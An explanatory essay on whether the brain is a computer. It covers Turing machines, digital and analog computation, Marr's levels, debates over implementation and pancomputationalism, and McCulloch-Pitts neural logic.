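# Is the human brain a computer, and could better machines make up the difference if it is not?

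## What does it mean to say that the brain is a computer?

The idea that the brain is a kind of computer is a working assumption in much of neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence. Philosophers call it the computational theory of mind. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), describe it as a family of research programmes, not a single doctrine. The idea is older than electronic computers. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that reasoning consists of addition and subtraction. The modern version dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts proposed that networks of nerve cells carry out logical operations.

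The sentence "the brain is a computer" has no settled meaning. Steven Horst observed in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* that neuroscientists often say this without making clear what they mean. Some people mean that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. Others mean that thinking is a form of computing, or that a machine running the right program would have a mind. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others, and telling them apart requires a few terms from the theory of computation.

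### Algorithms and Turing machines

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person, a clerk who did calculations by fixed rules for a business, a government or a research establishment. Such a set of rules is called an algorithm. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions that an algorithm must meet. The instructions must be exact and finite in number; they must produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person must be able, at least in principle, to carry them out with only pencil and paper; and following them must require no ingenuity.

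Long multiplication meets all four. To multiply 23 by 68, a pupil works out 23 × 8 = 184 and 23 × 60 = 1,380, then adds the two to get 1,564. The pupil needs to know the times tables and the rule for carrying, but not what multiplication is for.

The British mathematician Alan Turing turned the clerk into a mathematical model. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a device, now called a "Turing machine", that has a tape in place of paper. The tape consists of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, and it scans one square at a time. At each step, it may write or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change its condition. A finite table specifies what it does for every combination of condition and scanned symbol.

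Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, and needs only four conditions. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves right; in the second, it moves right; in the third, it prints 1 and moves right; in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first. A machine with a much longer table could do long multiplication, starting with 23 and 68 on its tape and stopping when it has written 1564.

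Each of these machines does one job, but Turing showed that a single universal machine can do all their jobs. It reads another machine's table, written in code on its tape, and follows the table step by step to print what that machine would have printed. This is why one laptop can run a calculator, a chess program and a weather model with no change to its circuits. A laptop is not quite a universal machine, though, because its memory is finite and a Turing machine's tape is endless.

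The American logician Alonzo Church arrived at an equivalent account of calculation in the same year by a different route. The Church–Turing thesis, named after both men, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything an algorithm can. Much of the evidence for it is that logicians proposed several very different definitions of algorithmic calculation, and all of them turned out to pick out the same set of functions (a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input). Turing did not think anyone could prove the thesis, because it links a mathematical definition to an informal idea. Some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible.

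The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a human being could work out by rote, as Copeland stresses, though people often read more into it. It leaves open whether some machine or natural process could do more. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, and it needs support from physics. Even a universal computer cannot compute everything. All possible Turing machines can be put in a numbered list, but the functions that take whole numbers to whole numbers cannot, because they form a larger infinity. Most of these functions therefore have no Turing machine that computes them.

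### One multiplication on three devices

An abacus, a laptop and a slide rule can all multiply 23 by 68. On the abacus, columns of beads stand for units, tens, hundreds and thousands. The user recalls the four products 20 × 60, 20 × 8, 3 × 60 and 3 × 8 and adds each to the beads in turn, so the total goes from 1,200 to 1,360, 1,540 and finally 1,564. Each bead either counts or does not, so the abacus has a finite set of distinct states. A system that works with such a set is digital.

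The laptop is digital too. Its circuits distinguish two ranges of voltage, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, so 23 becomes 10111 and 68 becomes 1000100. Since 68 is 64 + 4, a simple way to multiply them is to shift 10111 six places to the left, which multiplies it by 64 and gives 1,472, then shift the original pattern two places, which multiplies it by 4 and gives 92, and add the results. Using only two digits is an engineering convenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* mentions that some early electronic computers worked in decimal, and those computers were also digital.

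A slide rule has no digits in its working parts. It has two scales that slide along each other, and the mark for a number x lies log₁₀ x from the end of the scale, where log₁₀ x is the power to which 10 must be raised to get x. Because log₁₀(a × b) = log₁₀ a + log₁₀ b, laying two of these lengths end to end multiplies the two numbers. For 2.3 and 6.8, the lengths are about 0.3617 and 0.8325. They add up to 1.1942, and the mark at that distance is 15.64. In practice, nobody can read the scale that finely. The worked example in Following the Rules' *Basic Multiplication and Division* gives the answer as 15.6. The user has to keep track of the decimal point, and would get 1,560 for 23 × 68.

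On the usual definition, an analog device works with a continuously varying quantity, such as length in a slide rule. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) argues that this definition is wrong, because twentieth-century engineers built analog computers with parts whose output jumped from one value to another. One such part had rotating hands, like those of a clock, that opened and closed circuits as they turned. In Maley's view, these machines were analog because they represented larger numbers with larger physical quantities. Six volts stood for six, for example, whereas a digital machine holds six as a string of digits such as 110. Most writers still use "analog" for continuous systems, and both definitions count the slide rule as analog.

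All three devices do the same thing in one sense and different things in another. The standard way to describe this comes from *Vision* (1982), in which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information. His example was a cash register adding up prices, but multiplication works equally well.

The top level concerns what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Here the device computes multiplication, which takes 23 and 68 to 1,564. If the task is to find the total price of 23 tins at 68 pence each, multiplication is the only function that works, because a single tin must cost 68 pence and two piles of tins must cost the same whether bought separately or together.

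The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes. The representation makes some steps easy and others hard. Marr points out that multiplication is fairly simple in Arabic or binary numerals and very awkward in Roman ones. The bottom level is the material. A pupil who wrote down the same four products as the abacus user with a pencil, and added them in the same order, would differ from the abacus user only at this level. The slide rule and the abacus share only their function. Marr's example of an unusual material is Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used them to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses by the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

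### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. It fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, only when its combined input passes a threshold. The spike reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, most of which release chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of these changes. Marr estimated that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as neurons. Neurons are far slower than the components of a silicon chip.

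The comparison with digital machines first became attractive because a neuron either fires a spike or does not. McCulloch and Pitts wrote 1 for a spike and 0 for its absence, and showed that simplified networks of neurons could perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. John von Neumann in turn used their notation in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer. But a spike can come at any moment, so its timing varies continuously. For this reason, some researchers hold that the brain is neither wholly digital nor wholly analog.

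### Four claims in one sentence

People who call the brain a computer generally mean that it computes. Almost none of them believe that it is designed like a laptop, with a central processor, a separate memory and programs that a user can replace. Michael Rescorla, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, prefers the phrase "computing system" because "computer" suggests a programmable, general-purpose machine. Most Turing machines are not programmable. One that prints alternating 0s and 1s, for example, can do nothing else, but it still computes. So the fact that nobody can install software on a brain is not an objection to the theory.

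Brains and computers both use electricity, but this is an equally poor basis for comparing them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the similarity as superficial because Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical digital computer in the nineteenth century. Turing advised looking for similarities of function instead.

A more serious claim, the simulation claim, is that a digital computer could reproduce whatever the brain does that matters for behaviour. It requires that a program given the same inputs as a brain respond as the brain would, or in the same general pattern, but it does not specify how the brain produces its responses. The simulation claim follows from the physical Church–Turing thesis, at least for a computer with enough time and memory. It could also be true if the thesis is false, since a computer might be able to simulate the brain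 even if it could not simulate some exotic physical process elsewhere.

The computation claim goes further and holds that the brain is literally computing when it thinks, perceives and controls action. Computation here means a physical process that turns inputs into outputs by a rule that depends on the system's states and not on what the system is made of. The rules of long multiplication, for example, apply to digits whether the digits are ink, beads or voltages. Philosophers disagree about what else a physical system needs to count as computing. The computing need not be digital, so a brain that worked more like a slide rule than an abacus would still satisfy the claim.

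A computer can simulate something that does not itself compute, such as the weather. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each. It then uses the equations of physics to calculate how these will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. The program can follow a storm closely enough to predict where it will strike, but the storm itself is moving air and water. It computes nothing, unless every physical process computes, as a few philosophers believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same argument about rocks, rivers and planetary systems.

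The same is true of analog simulation. Maley describes an electronic circuit that solves the equation x″ + 3x′ + 16x = y, in which x is the position of a one-kilogram mass on a spring, x′ its velocity, x″ its acceleration and y the force on it. The voltage that represents x overshoots, swings back and forth and settles just as the mass does, but only the circuit is computing that motion.

A flawless simulation of a brain would therefore establish the simulation claim but not the computation claim. Similarly, Colombo and Piccinini note that Turing machines can mimic logical inference, but that it does not follow that people reason the way a Turing machine operates. To support the computation claim, we need a reason to think that the brain's own processes are computations, beyond the fact that a computer can model them.

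The last claim, sufficiency, is that carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind, whatever the material. Its defenders usually rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Someone can accept the computation claim and reject this one, for instance by holding that the brain computes but that a mind also depends on the brain's living chemistry. Much of the disagreement about sufficiency is over whether a simulated mind would be more like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, or a simulated abacus, which gives the real answer to 23 × 68.

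### Intelligence, consciousness and the compensation claim

The word "mind" covers both intelligence and consciousness, and the arguments apply to them differently. Intelligence is a matter of how well a system performs and over how wide a range of problems. Turing proposed to judge machines by their performance. He considered the question of whether machines can think too unclear, so he asked whether a digital computer could carry on a typed conversation so well that an interrogator would mistake it for a person. Consciousness is experience, such as the pain of a burn or how a red wall looks to the person seeing it. If the simulation claim is true, a machine could in principle have all the intelligence of a brain. The sufficiency claim is one answer to the further question of whether the machine would also have experiences.

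The compensation claim is that even if the computation claim is false, and brains work by some process other than computing, engineering can still give machines equal or greater intelligence, whether through speed, memory, large amounts of data or new kinds of hardware. Many people would conclude instead that if the brain is not a computer, computers can never be as intelligent as human beings. That conclusion follows only if no other process could do the same work as the brain's. People who accept the compensation claim reject that premise.

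In 1950, Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He remarked that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would soon give away a person pretending to be a machine. A laptop multiplies better than any clerk without copying the clerk's steps, so in this case a machine can make up for working differently. But multiplication is an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians can say exactly what a multiplier must produce, and nobody has a comparable definition for understanding a joke or running a household.

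Knowing whether the brain is a computer would not settle how far engineering can go with tasks like these. The brain might be a computer whose workings are too intricate or too expensive to reproduce, or it might not be a computer at all and machines might still overtake it by other means.

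## Is anything a computer if we choose to describe it as one?

The claim that the brain computes is informative only if some things do not compute. Some philosophers have argued that a brick wall carries out every computation a brain does. If so, the claim is equally true of walls and explains nothing about thinking. These arguments concern implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The theory that grew out of Turing's 1936 paper is pure mathematics and does not determine which physical objects count as his machines. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, compares the problem to counting clouds, where number theory doesn't help until someone has decided what counts as one cloud.

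### The simple mapping account

In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the simplest account of implementation, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the states of the computation so that the two change in step. An abacus meets this condition because we can label each arrangement of beads with a number so that the labels match the running total as the beads move. Many physical states can share a label, since a bead that sits a millimetre too high still counts.

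The account puts no limit on how different the states under one label may be, so it counts a great many things as computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the worry to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out that a pail of water contains a huge number of microscopic events. By chance, some of them might briefly match the steps of a human being's program.

In 1988, Putnam turned this suspicion into a proof and used it against the computational theory of mind. The proof concerns finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a table specifying which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the steps. For a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, the first step is to divide the time into seven one-minute stages. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from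 outside keeps altering it, so no physical state belongs to two stages.

We can now choose any automaton that takes no input, say one that goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can define "a" as any state the rock is in during stages 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "b" as any state it is in during stages 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. The proof doesn't depend on which rock or automaton we choose, so every ordinary object implements every automaton that takes no input.

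A rock cannot implement an automaton that must give particular outputs for particular inputs. For these automata, Putnam drew a weaker conclusion, that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether the number is prime before printing. By Putnam's reasoning, the first machine is also testing for primes. If the same held for brains, there would be no fact about which computation produces a person's responses.

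The American philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he asserted that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

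### A clock as a two-state automaton

A smaller example shows how much this kind of mapping leaves out. If we label a clock's states at 12:00 and 12:02 "A" and its states at 12:01 and 12:03 "B", the clock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B.

A lamp with a push-button switch has two states, off (A) and on (B). Pressing the button changes the state, and waiting does not. If the lamp starts in A and someone presses the button three times, it also goes A, B, A, B. The two devices differ only in what they would do in other circumstances.

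| Starting state and inputs | Lamp | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Start in A; press, press, press | A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B |
| Start in A; press, wait, press | A, B, B, A | A, B, A, B |
| Start in B; press, press, press | B, A, B, A | B, A, B, no label |

If we start the clock in B by setting it to 12:01, three minutes later it reaches 12:04, which the mapping does not cover. We can fix this by labelling every even minute A and every odd minute B. The clock then alternates reliably, and we can reasonably say that it implements a two-state automaton without inputs. But it still does not behave like the lamp, because it moves on to the next minute whether or not anyone presses a button. And if the automaton had further states, C and D, that this run never reached, no position of the clock would correspond to them.

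A rock is a weaker candidate for a computer than a clock is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rock warming in the morning sun, with its successive temperatures labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. At the same temperature in the evening, the rock would be cooling, so even the changes the mapping covers hold only for that morning.

### Computing something and computing everything

Putnam and Searle argue for unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every object performs every computation, or at least a vast number of them. Limited pancomputationalism is the view that every object performs some computation or other. Only the unlimited view would make it uninformative to call the brain a computer. If it were true, a brain and a kidney would both be recognising faces, playing chess and running a payroll.

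The limited view, that everything performs some computation, is much less of a problem for the claim that the brain is a computer. Everything has a temperature, but learning that a patient's is 40°C is still informative. Similarly, a rock might implement an automaton with one state, while a brain implements one with billions of interacting parts. Saying that the brain computes would then be trivial, but saying which computation it performs when it recognises a face would not. To be informative, the claim would have to specify the computations that make up thinking, perception and the control of action, which a useful theory of the brain has to do anyway.

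### Chalmers on causes and components

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, replied to Putnam that an automaton's table covers what would happen as well as what does happen. To implement the automaton, a system must follow the table however it comes to be in a given state, and it must do so for every entry, including those that a particular run never uses. Putnam's rock does neither. If conditions around it had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have moved into a state that is neither a nor b. Putnam did argue that someone could work out the rock's next state from its current one, but only if they also knew everything that would affect the rock during the following minute.

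Chalmers then found ways around his own requirement. If a clock also has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, each setting can represent a different starting state. The clock then implements every automaton that takes no input, including all the entries that a single run would miss. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because from any given start they can follow only one path, as a videotape of someone's life could.

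Adding inputs makes the requirement harder to meet, but it is still too easy. A device that records all its inputs is in a different physical state after every possible series of them, and we can label those states as we like. With a dial and such a record, the machine that always prints 0 would still count as testing for primes.

His solution was what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of the states of many components, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape. The table specifies how the next state of each component depends on the others. To implement this automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the table requires in every combination of states, not just those that actually occur.

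Cheating is still possible in theory, but every component would have to store the previous state of all the components. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. A system with as many components as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of brain time.

Chalmers admits that this solution has faults. He thinks the impossibly large cheat should not count as computing even in theory, but he has no satisfactory rule to exclude it. The requirement that components occupy separate regions is too strict for some ordinary computers, which move data from one part of memory to another as space becomes free. It would also be too strict for a brain if the same neurons served as parts of several components.

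Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, objects to the requirement that the physical states cause one another. When a clerk calculates on paper, each line is caused by the clerk's understanding and intentions, which nobody can yet describe in physical terms, rather than by the previous line. Yet Turing's machines were meant to model exactly this case. Chalmers can answer that the lines still depend on one another through the clerk, who would have written something different if the previous line had been different. The example therefore counts against requiring direct causation, but not against requiring that the system behave correctly in other circumstances.

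In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton running a given program. The clock and the lamp match in this way when someone presses the button three times. This result threatens the computation claim only if what a system computes doesn't depend on what it would have done with other inputs.

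Chalmers's account commits him to limited pancomputationalism, since everything implements an automaton with a single state. *Computation in Physical Systems* lists him among those who openly accept this. *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* defends a similar account and concludes that we should put up with the consequence.

### Whether computation needs an observer

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that physics alone does not make anything a symbol. We can discover an object's mass, but its states are 0s and 1s only to someone who treats them that way. Similarly, a rock may be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only when somebody uses or regards it as a chair. In Searle's view, a brain differs from an ordinary computer because it has no user to interpret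 its states. This argument is separate from his Chinese room, which concerns whether a program could produce understanding. The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner also holds that computation depends on an observer.

Searle thought it obvious that a digital computer could simulate the brain. He also accepted that we might find a pattern of events in someone's brain with the same structure as a running program, but he denied that the pattern would explain anything. He pointed out that a word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody thinks typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

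The typewriter is a poor example because it resembles the word processor only from the outside. Its levers do not correspond to the parts of the program, so by Chalmers's standard it does not implement the program. If the parts of a brain did affect one another as a program's table specifies, the table would describe the causes of the brain's behaviour. Chalmers agrees with Searle that observers choose which of a system's computations to describe, but he holds that observers do not determine whether the description is correct.

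### The mechanistic account

Searle contrasted computing with pumping blood, which a heart does whether or not anybody interprets it. The mechanistic account, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed in most detail, treats computing as the same sort of function. It holds that a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process physical variables according to a rule that depends on only some of their properties. The rule for a digital circuit, for example, depends on voltage but not on colour or temperature. Philosophers call this medium independence, because any material that can vary in the right ways could do the same job. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute, because digestion depends on particular chemical reactions. A rock does not compute either, because it has no function.

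The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. If a calculator gives 1,554 for 23 × 68, we want to say that it got the answer wrong. On a purely causal account, though, it has correctly computed some other function. The mechanistic account lets us say that the calculator has failed to do what it is for.

Maley argues that Piccinini's definition also covers door locks. A lock's input is the pattern of heights along a key, and its output is to open or stay shut. It follows a rule, ignores the key's colour and temperature, and has the function of responding to keys. Lawn sprinklers and torque wrenches also meet the definition. Piccinini could exclude them by counting only rules that someone has defined abstractly in advance, as engineers do for digital circuits. But that would exclude brains too, since neuroscientists have to measure neurons to work out the rules they follow.

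Piccinini and Sonya Bahar gave two reasons for thinking that neural signals are medium-independent: spikes are similar whether they come from the eye or the ear, and a silicon circuit could produce them. Maley replies that the similarity of the spikes shows only that different causes can have the same effect. He also argues that being producible in silicon doesn't make spikes medium-independent, because corkscrews can be made of many materials too, and Piccinini himself classes them as medium-dependent.

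How serious this problem is depends on whether it is absurd to say that a lock computes. A lock accepts some sequences of heights in a key's cuts and rejects others, as many simple automata do with sequences of symbols. Someone could accept that locks compute and still hold that brains compute something far more interesting. Piccinini cannot easily take this position, because he wants his account to distinguish computers from other mechanisms.

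Maley would keep the mechanisms but also require them to process representations, meaning states that stand for something. Differential gears let the wheels of a car turn at different speeds, and the same kind of gears did arithmetic in mechanical analog computers. In Maley's view, only the gears in the computer were computing, because only their rotation stood for a number. The drawback is that philosophers don't agree on what makes one thing represent another. Maley also has to deny that a machine computes when it rearranges meaningless symbols, even if it is a physical copy of a Turing machine.

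### The robust mapping account

Piccinini has since returned to mappings, in a 2024 book with the engineer Neal Anderson. *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* describes their main condition as an equivalence of information. If several physical states share a label, each must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the label does. Putnam's rock fails this condition because we can tell from its exact state at 12:05 how far the automaton has got, but not from the label "b".

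This condition also excludes the clock, even though it alternates reliably. We can tell from a reading of 12:02 that the automaton has reached its second A, which we cannot tell from the label "A" alone. The lamp avoids this problem because its switch is in the same position whenever the lamp is on. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the condition also defeats an argument for unlimited pancomputationalism modelled on Chalmers's constructions. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that both the limited and the unlimited view are false.

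They separate usefulness to an agent from their other conditions. A system that meets those conditions has a "robust" computational description, and one that an agent could also use to compute has a "strong" one. A laptop has a strong description. A brain could have a robust one without having a user, so Searle's question about who the user is would not need an answer.

Some philosophers think that the search for a dividing line is a mistake. André Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, argues that computational descriptions could be informative even if every object satisfied all of them. A pack of cards is fifty-two things if we count cards and one if we count packs, but counting is not trivial, because we normally know what we are counting. Schweizer likewise keeps the simple mapping account and regards computation as a human convention. He points out that Putnam's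 and Searle's arguments have never troubled electrical engineers. A computational description helps us predict what a laptop will do but hardly helps with a stone.

Anderson and Piccinini reply that both ways of counting the pack reflect how it really divides into parts, whereas Putnam's labels reflect nothing about the rock. This seems right. Someone who knows there are fifty-two cards can predict that four players will get thirteen each. We cannot use Putnam's labels to predict what the rock will do in the eighth minute, because we have to wait for the rock to do it before we can label it. Schweizer's comparison of the laptop and the stone also needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that the laptop is organised in a way the stone is not.

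### Wolpert and Korbel's framework

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) approach the problem from the physics of changing systems. A laptop's designers decide in advance which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1. Nobody did this for brains, cells or ant colonies, so a scientist who wants to treat one as a computer has to infer or impose a code.

The framework describes the physical system and the computation in the same terms. The physical system has a set of states X and a rule f, which gives the state at a later time t′ that follows from the state at time t. The computation has its own set of states Y and its own rule g. An encoding, φ, assigns to each computational state y a group of physical states, φ(y), and no physical state belongs to two groups. The physical system emulates the computation if, for every y and every pair of times,

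f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

In words, every physical state that stands for a computational state y must turn into one that stands for whatever y turns into. To check this, we choose a computational state, pick any physical state that stands for it, let the physical system run, and decode the result. With the clock, we might choose A, pick 12:02 and wait a minute. The clock then shows 12:03, which decodes as B, the state that follows A in the alternating automaton. The clock also passes if we repeat the check with any other minute, even or odd.

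So far, the framework allows the encoding and decoding to do the entire computation. We could chalk "1564" on a rock and declare that the marked rock encodes the problem 23 × 68. A minute later, we would read off the right answer, though the rock had not changed. Wolpert and Korbel note that people usually want to exclude such cases but seldom say so. They suggest limiting how hard the encoding and decoding may be, for example by requiring that the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

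The same idea answers Chalmers's example of the clock and dial. To say which state of a complicated automaton the ten-thousandth tick stood for, we would generally have to run the automaton for ten thousand steps ourselves. We would then have done the computation, and the clock would only have counted the steps.

Even with strict limits on the code, one system can perform many computations. Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof for systems that can act as a universal Turing machine. If we consider only the starting states that contain a particular program, such a system computes whatever that program computes, and there are infinitely many programs. The goal in this framework is therefore to find the set of all computations that a system emulates. Wolpert and Korbel say the question of which one is "the" computation is ill-posed, though they think a general theory has to begin by answering it.

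There are still facts about what a brain computes. Once someone proposes a computation and a code, the brain either satisfies the condition or does not, and no observer can change the result. But the framework does not pick out one computation as the brain's own. Neuroscientists often pick one by giving an animal a task, assuming its brain is well adapted to it, and asking which procedure would produce the activity they record. Marr's top level of explanation relies on a similar judgement about what a system is for. Wolpert and Korbel caution that an animal's basic goal is often unclear, and that most natural systems have no known goal.

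The brain also receives new inputs all the time and works on several overlapping tasks, but the basic definition describes a system that starts in some state and then runs undisturbed. Wolpert and Korbel leave systems that are constantly open to the world for future research.

### What the accounts imply about the brain

On the simple mapping account, the brain and the skull around it both compute everything. Chalmers's account implies that the brain certainly computes and that it implements many automata at once, which differ in the parts of the brain they describe and in how much detail. Chalmers leaves open whether any of these automata captures what matters for the mind. The relevant causes might vary continuously, in which case an automaton with a finite number of states might miss something.

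For the mechanistic account, the main question is whether the rules that neurons follow depend on what neurons are made of. Piccinini and Bahar think they don't, because what matters about a series of spikes is its rate and timing. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whom Maley quotes, object that a neuron's firing rate is simply one of its biological properties. Maley would also ask whether neural activity represents anything, and he notes that many neuroscientists already describe it as if it did.

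Anderson and Piccinini hold that cognition involves computation in their sense, but that finding its physical signature in neural tissue will take empirical research. This may be difficult because synapses change with experience. Two states of a brain area that seem to play the same role may still carry traces of different histories, in which case they could not share a label under the equivalence condition. Kersten adds that the book concentrates on computer science and engineering, and that its relation to neuroscientists' use of computational models is unclear.

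Searle argued that the brain is not intrinsically a computer and that no experiment could show that it is. But he accepted that the brain is a physical mechanism and that a computer could simulate it.

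## What are the arguments that the mind is computation?

Searle's concession that a computer could simulate the brain doesn't show that the brain computes. The main arguments that it does are based on the on-off firing of nerve cells, the pain of an octopus, the way one thought leads to another, and the success of artificial intelligence. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, reviews several arguments for the view, including those from the firing of nerve cells and from the way thinking is sensitive to meaning, and considers none of them conclusive. The main arguments also don't all support the same claim.

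### Logic from nerve cells

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the fact that a neuron either fires or does not. Its model neurons share one clock. At each tick, a model neuron adds up the signals reaching it and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose A and B are two input neurons, each worth 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. We multiply each by the weight of its connection, add the results, and set the threshold at 2. Different weights then give different logical operations.

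| Unit | Weight from A | Weight from B | Fires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 2 | A fired, or B, or both |
| AND | 1 | 1 | A and B both fired |
| A AND NOT B | 2 | −2 | A fired and B did not |

The original model represents a weight of 2 as two connections from the same neuron, and a single inhibitory input stops a neuron from firing. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks can do the same things if inhibition only subtracts from a neuron's total input, though perhaps not in the same time.

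No single unit of this kind can compute exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". Such a unit would have to stay silent when neither input fired, so its threshold t would be more than 0. It would have to fire for A alone and for B alone, so each weight would be at least t. The two weights would then add up to at least 2t, so the unit would wrongly fire when both inputs did.

Three units can compute "A or B but not both". One computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and an OR unit receives their outputs. If only A fires, the first two units get totals of 2 and −2, so the first fires and makes the OR unit fire. If A and B both fire, each of the first two units gets 2 − 2 = 0, and the OR unit does not fire.

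McCulloch and Pitts generalised this method. For any network without loops, they showed how to write a logical formula that describes when each neuron fires. They also showed how to build a network for any suitable formula. The main restriction is that the formula cannot require a neuron to fire when all the inputs have been silent. Engineers still design digital circuits in much this way.

Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove that their networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can, though many writers credit them with doing so. They asserted, without proof, that a network could match a Turing machine if it had a tape and the means to read and write on it, and they expected a network without a tape to compute less. The American logician Stephen Kleene later proved that networks without a tape are equivalent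 to finite-state automata.

These results apply to the brain only if real neurons are units of this kind, or near enough. McCulloch and Pitts knew that this was an idealisation. They assumed, for instance, that connections never change, although learning changes them. They argued that a fixed network with loops is formally equivalent to one that learns, but added that this equivalence was not a factual explanation, and that temporary changes in a neuron's responsiveness depended on continuous electrical and chemical processes. The assumption of a common clock matters even more. It let them use logic where earlier theorists had used differential equations, and without it "A and B fired at the same tick" has no exact meaning.

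McCulloch and Pitts's own example shows that a network can reproduce an effect without matching the network in the brain. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but longer contact feels cold. They designed a network in which the neuron for heat fires if the cold receptor was active three ticks ago but not two ticks ago, and the neuron for cold fires if that receptor was active at both of the last two ticks. This network reproduces the illusion, but they remarked that others would too, and concluded that we cannot work out a person's neural network from behaviour alone.

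The proof shows that very simple parts, none of which understands logic, can carry out logical operations when someone connects them correctly. It lends some support to the simulation claim, because a network can produce any behaviour that we can specify exactly as a pattern of on-off inputs and outputs over a limited time. It supports the computation claim only as far as real neurons resemble the model ones. Piccinini doubts that anyone would now defend the idealisations in their original form, or the further assumption that each spike expresses a proposition.

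### Pain in humans and octopuses

In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, just as temperature in a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) argued against this view. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state, every creature that feels pain must be able to be in that state, whether it is a mammal, a reptile, an octopus or an extraterrestrial. Putnam thought this very unlikely.

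Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described organisms as probabilistic automata, which resemble Turing machines except that the table gives only the probability of each next state. The table also covers what the organism senses and how it moves. To feel pain, an organism would need a table that included preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals the organism strongly prefers to avoid. Only these requirements distinguish organisms that can feel pain from everything else, because, as Putnam acknowledged, everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Two decades later he based his proof about rocks on a similar idea.

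The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument against the brain-state theory as follows:

1. At least some kinds of mental state are multiply realisable, meaning that different kinds of physical state can underlie them.
2. If different kinds of physical state can underlie a kind of mental state, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

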